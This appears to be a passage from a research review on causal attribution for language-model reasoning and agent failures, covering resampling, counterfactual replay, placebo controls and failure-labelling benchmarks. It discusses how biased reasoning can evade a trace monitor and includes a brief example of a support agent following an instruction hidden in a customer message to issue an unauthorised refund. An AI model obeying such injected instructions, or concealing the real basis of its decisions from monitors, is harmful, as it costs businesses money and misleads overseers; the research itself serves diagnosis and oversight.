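Part of the increase would occur without any hint, because the beginning of any trace that ends in a wrong answer tends to lead towards that answer. A good control would be traces that reached the same wrong answer without a hint. A comparison across all the traces avoids this problem. The word "Wait", which often introduces a second thought, appeared 30 per cent less often when the prompt contained a hint, a difference no reader could notice in a single trace.

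Macar and colleagues found something similar when Qwen3-8B decided whether to offer job applicants an interview. The model read identical résumés under names typical of different demographic groups. The researchers clustered similar sentences from its reasoning and used resampling to measure how much each cluster raised or lowered the chance of an offer. Sentences that made an offer more likely tended to appear more often for Black women than for white men, with a correlation of 0.25. This matches the direction of the bias that Karvonen and Marks had found with the same prompts.

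On average, differences in which sentences appeared accounted statistically for 77.5 per cent of the gap in decisions. This may overstate the sentences' causal role, since the calculation didn't use resampling. A sentence such as "Therefore, the answer is no" predicts the decision almost perfectly, but resampling shows that writing it has hardly any effect, because the earlier reasoning has already determined the decision.

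The text can also lag behind the model's preference. In Okcu and colleagues' grid world, the move that gpt-oss-20b preferred when forced to choose typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. The researchers could identify the sentence in which the model first settled on its move in writing for 753 decisions. In all but one of them, the preference had stabilised before that sentence, by a median of 523 tokens. The remaining reasoning may still matter, since we can tell that a preference has stabilised only by seeing that it never changes afterwards.

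The effects of the hint and the names are harder for a monitor to detect than a false statement would be. Every sentence in a nudged trace might be reasonable, with the bias only in which reasonable sentences the model wrote. Comparing many traces with and without the hint can reveal that bias, but resampling requires so many continuations that it is more practical for studying a decision afterwards than for checking an agent while it works.

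## Which step of an agent's trajectory changed the outcome?

An agent that takes 20 steps and chooses among five actions at each one has 5²⁰, or about 9.5 × 10¹³, possible sequences of actions. If a run fails, we can't compare it with all of them to explain why. We also can't swap one action and keep the rest, because the new action changes what the agent sees next, and so what it does.

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from numerical rewards, a simple way around the first problem is to let the user name the alternative sequence. Suppose a warehouse robot took a long corridor and someone asks why it didn't take the short one. A simulator can run both routes and compare their expected rewards. With invented numbers, the long route loses 20 points for time and 5 for the risk of a collision, while the short one loses 12 and 50. The long route is better by 37 points because it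 loses 8 more for time but 45 fewer for collision risk. The robot therefore avoided the short corridor because it is more dangerous.

This works well when there is a simulator, a reward for each step and a user who has a particular sequence in mind. But a person whose agent has failed usually has only an outcome in mind, and many sequences would have led to success. Most methods for language-model agents therefore change one step and let the agent choose everything after it. In the 20-step example, this leaves 80 alternatives, although each needs several runs because the agent won't always continue the same way.

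### Three ways to build the alternative run

*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text game in which an agent meets a bear in the woods and picks option 2, to hide. We want to know what the agent would have done if it had met a lion in the jungle instead, where option 2 is to face the lion and options 1 and 3 are the cautious ones. The answer depends on what we carry over from the first situation, such as the option number or the agent's caution.

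One possibility is to carry over the agent's luck. A language model's next token depends on its probabilities and on random numbers, and Gumbel-max sampling keeps the two apart. For every token *v*, the software draws a random number *U*ᵥ from a fixed distribution, called the Gumbel distribution, and then picks the token with the highest value of

log *p*ᵥ + *U*ᵥ.

Over many draws, each token comes up in proportion to its probability. We build the alternative trajectory by changing the prompt and reusing the same draws. In this invented example, someone changes a customer-service agent's prompt by adding an instruction to check orders first.

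| Action | Draw | Probability, original prompt | Total | Probability, new prompt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.59 | 0.7 | −0.26 |
| Refund | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.00 | 0.2 | −0.41 |
| Reply | 0.3 | 0.2 | −1.31 | 0.1 | −2.00 |

The agent issued a refund, but with the same random draws and the new sentence in the prompt, it would have searched. A single fresh run with the new prompt couldn't have shown this, because with different draws the agent might have searched under the old prompt too.

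Randomness in the environment is harder to reuse than the agent's own. Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, studied an agent that configures a 5G base station from an operator's written request and then reports the network's speed and delay. They could keep the agent's random draws, but not the chance events in the network, such as bursts of traffic. They trained a neural network to infer those events from the 5G network's behavior, then ran a simulator with the inferred events and a different request.

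In 100 test cases, the average error in predicted throughput was 0.15 with this method, compared with 0.28 for a fresh run on the "real" network and 0.33 for one on the simulator. The fresh run on the network did worse than this method because it had different traffic. The "real" network was itself an emulator built with the same software as the simulator, so inferring the events of an actual network may be much harder.

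In the bear and lion example, reusing the draws gives a strange answer. If nobody kept the draws, we have to infer them from the chosen token, and Pona and colleagues point out that this always makes the same token more likely in the new situation. The agent picked "2" in the woods, so it becomes more likely to pick "2" in the jungle, where "2" means facing the lion.

Pona and colleagues instead carry over the meaning of the action, here whether it was cautious. Suppose the agent's ordinary probabilities in the jungle are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 for options 1, 2 and 3. Options 1 and 3 are the cautious ones, so the agent acts cautiously half the time. If we raise the probability of caution to 0.9 because we saw the agent hide from the bear, options 1 and 3 keep their original ratio and become 0.54 and 0.36, while option 2 falls to 0.10.

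They tested this mainly on generated text. In one test, they had GPT-2 write short biographies and altered its internal vectors to shift the subjects from men to women. The most likely profession changed in 40 per cent of cases when they reused the token draws, but in only 4 per cent when they carried over the profession. The 4 per cent figure is close to guaranteed to be low, since the method uses the profession to choose the alternative. For agents in games, they give only illustrative cases.

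The third possibility is to carry over nothing and sample afresh, as in the resampling of written reasoning.

| What carries over | Question | Answer for the lion |
|---|---|---|
| The random draws | What would this run have done with the same luck? | Probably option 2, facing the lion |
| The meaning of the action | What would an agent that had been this cautious have done? | Probably option 1 or 3 |
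| Nothing | What does this agent usually do when it meets a lion? | Options 1, 2 and 3 with their ordinary probabilities |

We can't determine by testing the model whether to carry over the draws or the meaning. Averaged over the randomness, both methods give the model's ordinary probabilities in the jungle. They differ only in which jungle run they match with each woods run, and nobody can observe the same run in both places. If the software uses Gumbel-max sampling and keeps its draws, the token-level answer is true of that software, but another sampling procedure with identical probabilities could give a different answer.

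Studies of failed agents mostly use new random draws rather than reusing those from the original run. A developer who wants to fix an agent cares more about how often it fails than about what one run would have produced with the same draws. Reusing draws is also difficult. Hosted models can give different outputs for the same input even with random sampling turned off. And once two runs have diverged, the fortieth draw applies to a different sentence in each.

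### Redrawing one step

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) applies fresh sampling to whole trajectories. In one example, a customer-support agent receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The harm happens when the agent issues the refund, but by then it is only carrying out its earlier decision.

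To find the step that mattered, Shah's method does the following for each step in turn:

1. It restores the run to just before that step, with all earlier steps unchanged.
2. It has the same model choose the action again and continue to the end, many times.
3. It compares the share of bad outcomes with the original run, which ended badly.

Other versions of the second step force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history or switch to a different model.

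The size of the effect alone doesn't identify the step, because resampling one step also resamples all the later ones. Suppose the agent decides on a refund in 40 per cent of runs and always carries out its decision.

| Step redrawn | Bad outcomes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 40% | 0.60 |
| Decide to refund | 40% | 0.60 |
| Issue the refund | 100% | 0 |
| Write the confirmation | 100% | 0 |

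Redrawing the order lookup seems to matter as much as redrawing the decision only because the agent then decides again. Shah therefore chooses the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. He calls this step the point of commitment because redrawing anything after it no longer prevents the failure. In this example, it is the decision to refund.

The rule ignores how large the effect is. Suppose the agent would change its mind 5 per cent of the time just before issuing the refund. With 20 continuations this would rarely be detectable, and the rule would still choose the decision, but with a thousand it would choose the step that issues the refund. The answer therefore depends partly on how much computing time someone spends, unless they set a minimum size for the effect.

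Redrawing steps also can't identify a cause that always produces the same outcome. If the instruction hidden in the customer's message always makes the agent issue a refund, redrawing any step leads to the same bad outcome, so every step's measured effect is zero. We would have to edit the message to see that it was responsible. Shah's method allows this, but someone has to suspect the message first.

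### Failures that take two mistakes

Some failures happen only when two things go wrong. Suppose an agent sends a customer's data to a stranger only if it opens the wrong record and then skips a check. Forcing the right action at either step would prevent the failure, so each step seems fully responsible.

Shah divides the blame with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing a joint result among the people who produced it. Suppose each mistake independently has a 0.3 chance of recurring whenever the agent chooses again. We can keep either, both or neither of the original mistakes and redraw the rest.

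| Mistakes held in place | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.09 |
| Wrong record only | 0.30 |
| Skipped check only | 0.30 |
| Both | 1.00 |

Together, the two mistakes raise the probability of failure from 0.09 to 1.00, an increase of 0.91. If we add the wrong record first, it contributes 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21. If we add it after the skipped check, it contributes 1.00 − 0.30 = 0.70. Its Shapley value is the average of these two contributions, 0.455. The skipped check has the same Shapley value, so the two add up to 0.91.

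Redrawing one step at a time gives a different result. Redrawing the first step also redraws the second, which lowers the probability of failure from 1 to 0.09, an effect of 0.91. Redrawing only the second step lowers it from 1 to 0.30, an effect of 0.70. The two effects add up to 1.61, which is more than the original probability of failure, because part of the blame is counted twice.

Shah tested both methods on small artificial models in which he had decided beforehand which steps mattered. In a three-step model, the commitment rule found the pivotal step. In another, which adds an irrelevant third step to the example above, the estimated Shapley values were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0. These tests show that the calculations work, but not that they find the cause of real failures. Shah's only example with an agent is the support case, which used mock tools and had no independent answer to check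 against.

A real trajectory would add two difficulties. The first is the number of runs, because 20 steps have about a million combinations of held and redrawn steps. Shah samples the orders at random, but even one order with 20 continuations per combination takes about 400 runs. The second is that a late step that is held in place may no longer make sense after an earlier one has changed. If the agent now opens a different record, its original next action may refer to a customer it has never looked up.

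### Testing a diagnosis with a placebo

Replay can also test an explanation someone else has proposed. If someone identifies step 12 as the mistake, we can correct that step and see whether the agent now succeeds. But the agent might have succeeded on a second try anyway, so we also need to restart from step 12 with the original action. If 60 per cent of runs succeed with the correction and 45 per cent succeed with the original action, only the difference of 15 percentage points is evidence for the explanation.

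In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) built a benchmark on this comparison. The agents work in the simulated back office of an online shop, where they issue refunds, cancel orders and correct the stock. A second model, the diagnoser, reads a complete failed run and names one step and one replacement action. Five times, the software restores the shop to its state before that step, carries out the replacement and lets the original agent continue. It also does this five times with the original action. Canale and Soulis call these unchanged reruns the placebo, and the difference between the two success rates "causal repair".

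The diagnoser can't pass advice to the agent, because the software deletes explanatory text from the replacement action and shortens other free text. The benchmark has 62 failures, averaging 66 steps. Canale and Soulis kept only failures that the agent tended to repeat, both when it restarted the task from the beginning and when it restarted just before its first irreversible action. From that point, it recovered without help only 3.5 per cent of the time.

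In one run, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. It failed because its e-mail to the customer was missing something. The 13 diagnosers proposed several different corrections.

| Correction | Diagnosers | Success | Placebo | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the e-mail (step 43) | 7 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| Rewrite the e-mail (step 43) | 2 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
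| Look up one order (step 34) | 2 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Look up a different order (step 34) | 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| Increase a refund from €2.66 to €12.26 (step 42) | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

Changing the refund made things worse, since the original amount had been compatible with success. The table also shows that there may be no single step that changed the outcome. Looking up an order at step 34 and rewriting the e-mail at step 43 both helped, much as two different edits can each change a classifier's label. Canale and Soulis say that their score credits any effective correction and doesn't identify where the failure began.

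Across the 62 failures, average causal repair ranged from 32.3 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 51.3 for Grok 4.7. The order of the models means little, because none of the 78 pairwise differences was significant after correction for multiple tests. More reasoning raised Haiku's score to 47.4, so part of the range reflects how much reasoning each model was allowed. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model, perhaps because some of them needed more than one correction.

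When Canale and Soulis restarted runs from a random step without changing anything, 27.7 per cent succeeded, compared with 3.5 per cent from the first irreversible action. The placebo therefore has to start from the same step as the correction. Subtracting the placebo can also change which diagnoser looks better. DeepSeek V4 Pro's corrections led to success slightly more often than GPT-6.1 Sol's, by 53.2 to 50.6 per cent. After subtracting the placebo, GPT-6.1 Sol was ahead by 45.2 points to 42.3, although a gap this small could be due to chance.

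Scores for individual failures are much less reliable than the averages. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed every failure a second time, it chose the same step in 74 per cent of them, and the causal repair for each failure differed by 21 points on average between the two diagnoses. Explaining one particular failure would require more than one diagnosis and more than five continuations.

### Does a good diagnosis mean the failure was preventable?

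Canale and Soulis tested whether a model that can explain a failure afterwards would also notice it in time. They had models supervise the same runs as the runs unfolded. Before each irreversible action, the supervisor saw the run so far and could allow the action or replace it, but it could replace only one action per run. It didn't know whether the run would fail. To measure false alarms, they included 25 runs that had succeeded.

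Four models did both tasks on the 62 failed runs. The table gives their causal repair in points.

| Model | Diagnosis afterwards | Live supervision | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45.2 | 30.6 | −14.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.1 | 32.9 | −4.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.1 | 45.5 | −1.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32.3 | 35.5 | +3.2 |

Only GPT-6.1 Sol's difference was significant. This supervisor tended to use its single intervention early, and 81 per cent of its interventions made the agent read something, compared with 41 to 48 per cent for the other supervisors. An agent that reads the right document at step 10 can still make the same mistake at step 40, when the supervisor has no intervention left.

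So a good diagnosis doesn't guarantee prevention, but the evidence for a general gap between the two is weak, since three of the four models did about equally well at both. The tasks also differ, because the diagnoser knows that the run failed, sees how it ended and can change any step. A diagnoser limited to the steps before irreversible actions would be a closer comparison, though 90 per cent of GPT-6.1 Sol's diagnoses already named such a step.

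### What labelled benchmarks measure

Most research on failed agents relies on annotators instead of replay. They read each failed run and label the decisive step, and a method scores a point if it names the same step. The best-known benchmark of this kind, Who&When (Zhang et al., 2025), has 184 failed runs by teams of agents, 126 from automatically generated teams and 58 from handcrafted ones. The best methods in the original study found the labelled step in about 25 per cent of the runs from generated teams and 9 per cent of those from handcrafted teams.

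These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how well guessing would do. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) compared methods with rules that ignore the content of the run, such as always choosing the last step. Choosing the last step was right 67 to 96 per cent of the time on three groups of runs in the paper's own collection, which is built on the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. On Who&When, no such rule did better than 16 per cent, so the higher range doesn't apply there, although Canale and Soulis describe it as a result on existing suites.

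| Runs | Best simple rule | Accuracy of the rule | Best method that reads the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, retail | Last step | 96% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, airline | Last step | 88% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, airline | Last step | 67% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, airline | Last step | 15% | 32% |
| Who&When, handcrafted | Last step | 12% | 17% |
| Who&When, generated | First step | 16% | 30% |

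The last column covers methods that Naagarajan and Streif ran themselves. Some published systems do much better on Who&When, reaching 52 per cent on generated runs and 29 per cent on handcrafted ones. But the original study's best result on the handcrafted runs, about 9 per cent, was worse than always choosing the last step.

The last step does so well on the Llama runs because of a labelling convention. In most of these failures, the agent gave up while it could still have completed the task, for instance by passing the customer to a human. In such cases, the convention is to label the step where the agent gave up. When Naagarajan and Streif explained this to a Mistral model that was judging the Llama 8B airline runs, its accuracy rose from 41 to 85 per cent, so its low score had mostly reflected a different idea of what "decisive" means.

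Naagarajan and Streif also used replay to look for a point of no return. After each action that changed the database, they checked whether the correct actions could still produce the required result. Only 66 of 596 failures (11 per cent) contained an action that made this impossible. This action tended to come in the middle of the run, and picking the last step identified it hardly better than guessing. The share of failures with such an action ranged from zero for one Mistral agent on airline tasks to 87 per cent for GPT-4.1 on a telecoms task.

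The last step may still be a correct answer for the other failures. If an agent gave up when it could have continued, redrawing that decision might well make the run succeed, and then Shah's rule would also select it. But a developer learns very little from "it failed because it gave up". It would be more useful to know why the agent gave up at that point rather than trying another search, which probably depends on what it had seen before.

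The labelled step may also be just one of several errors in a run. On TRAIL, another benchmark of agent runs, 81 per cent of the runs contain more than one annotated error, with an average of about four. Agreement between diagnosers on the step isn't a good substitute for a working correction either. Canale and Soulis ranked their 13 diagnosers by how often each chose the step that the others most often chose. GPT-6 Astra came first, with 87 per cent agreement, but was eighth in causal repair, and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.43.

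Simple rules also score lower under replay. Canale and Soulis made GPT-6.1 Sol correct the last step of every run but let it choose the replacement. Its causal repair fell from 45.2 to 28.1 points. It stayed well above zero partly because some failures consisted of a single missing action at the end.

### Finding the step without replay

Replay only works if the environment can be restored. A real refund or e-mail can't be undone, and a website may have changed since the run. In these cases we can only read the trajectory, and the most visible problem in it may be a consequence of an earlier mistake. In one Who&When run, an agent clicks the wrong link at step 12 and lands on an irrelevant page. It then spends many steps trying to recover, and these look worse than the click.

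SOAP, a method from Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, tries to correct for this. An open language model reads the run, and SOAP gives each step a base score S based on how much the model's internal vector for that step differs from those of ordinary steps. It then uses the model's attention to estimate how much each later step draws on each earlier one. A step's final score is

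S + γB,

where B is the average base score of the later steps, weighted by how much they draw on this one, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the wrong click has a base score of 2 and a failed recovery attempt at the end has a score of 5. If the attempt is the only later step that draws on the click and γ is 1, the click ends up with 7. The attempt stays at 5, because nothing comes after it.

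With Qwen3.5-9B as the reader, SOAP found the labelled step in 47.6 per cent of the generated Who&When runs and 34.5 per cent of the handcrafted ones. ErrorProbe, the best alternative with the same model, found it in 39.7 and 21.8 per cent. The test used only half of each group, which left 29 handcrafted runs. SOAP doesn't need labels to build its reference vectors, but Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used labelled runs to choose its settings, including γ.

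Attention is weak evidence about causes. It shows which earlier steps help the model reading the run process a later one, but that model may not be the one that acted, and the agent may have relied on something else. High agreement with the labels wouldn't show that attention identifies causes, because the labels are judgements by people who also only read the run.

Reading is still useful when replay is possible but takes many runs. Testing every step of a 66-step run, with five continuations and five placebo runs for each, would take 660 runs. If a method like SOAP first picked out the five most suspicious steps, testing those would take 50 runs.

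### Where two runs first differ

It seems easier to explain a failure by comparing it with a successful run of the same task and looking for the first difference. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (Shi, Pang and Li, 2026) applies this method to 2,004 pairs of runs. In each pair, the same model did the same task with the same available actions. In one run it wrote its actions in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), as named tools with labelled arguments, and in the other it wrote them on a command line.

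They define the first divergence as the first step at which the two runs differ in the action, whether and how it fails, its result, or how the agent recovers. Writing the same action in two formats doesn't count. 94.3 per cent of the pairs diverged by this definition, usually near the beginning.

The first divergence often doesn't explain the outcome. In one pair of runs, the agent had to grow an orange plant from seed. It went to the greenhouse in both runs, then referred to the seed in different ways. This counted as a divergence, but the agent succeeded both times.

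The totals show that other pairs also diverged but had the same outcome. On household tasks, DeepSeek-v4-Flash failed one of 134 tasks with the command line and six with MCP, so at most seven pairs had different outcomes. Only 115 of all 2,004 pairs never diverged. Even if all 115 were DeepSeek household pairs, the other 19 household pairs would have diverged, and at least 12 of those would have had the same outcome.

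Another pair of runs differs in a way that looks more like an explanation. The task was to buy a men's dress shirt. The MCP run bought one, but the command-line run's first search failed because the apostrophe in "men's" broke the command. The agent's second attempt, without the apostrophe, did carry out a search, but it also left out "machine wash", which the MCP search had included. The agent eventually ran out of steps. The cause could be the failed command, the different search wording or something much later.

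We could separate these possibilities by restoring the command-line run to its first search and replacing the broken command with a working one. One version would use the MCP run's exact words and another would leave out "machine wash", and we would let the agent continue several times from each. For the placebo, we would run the broken command again and let the agent continue. If the agent bought the shirt about as often after the placebo as after the working commands, the apostrophe would not be why one of the runs failed, even though it is where they first differed.
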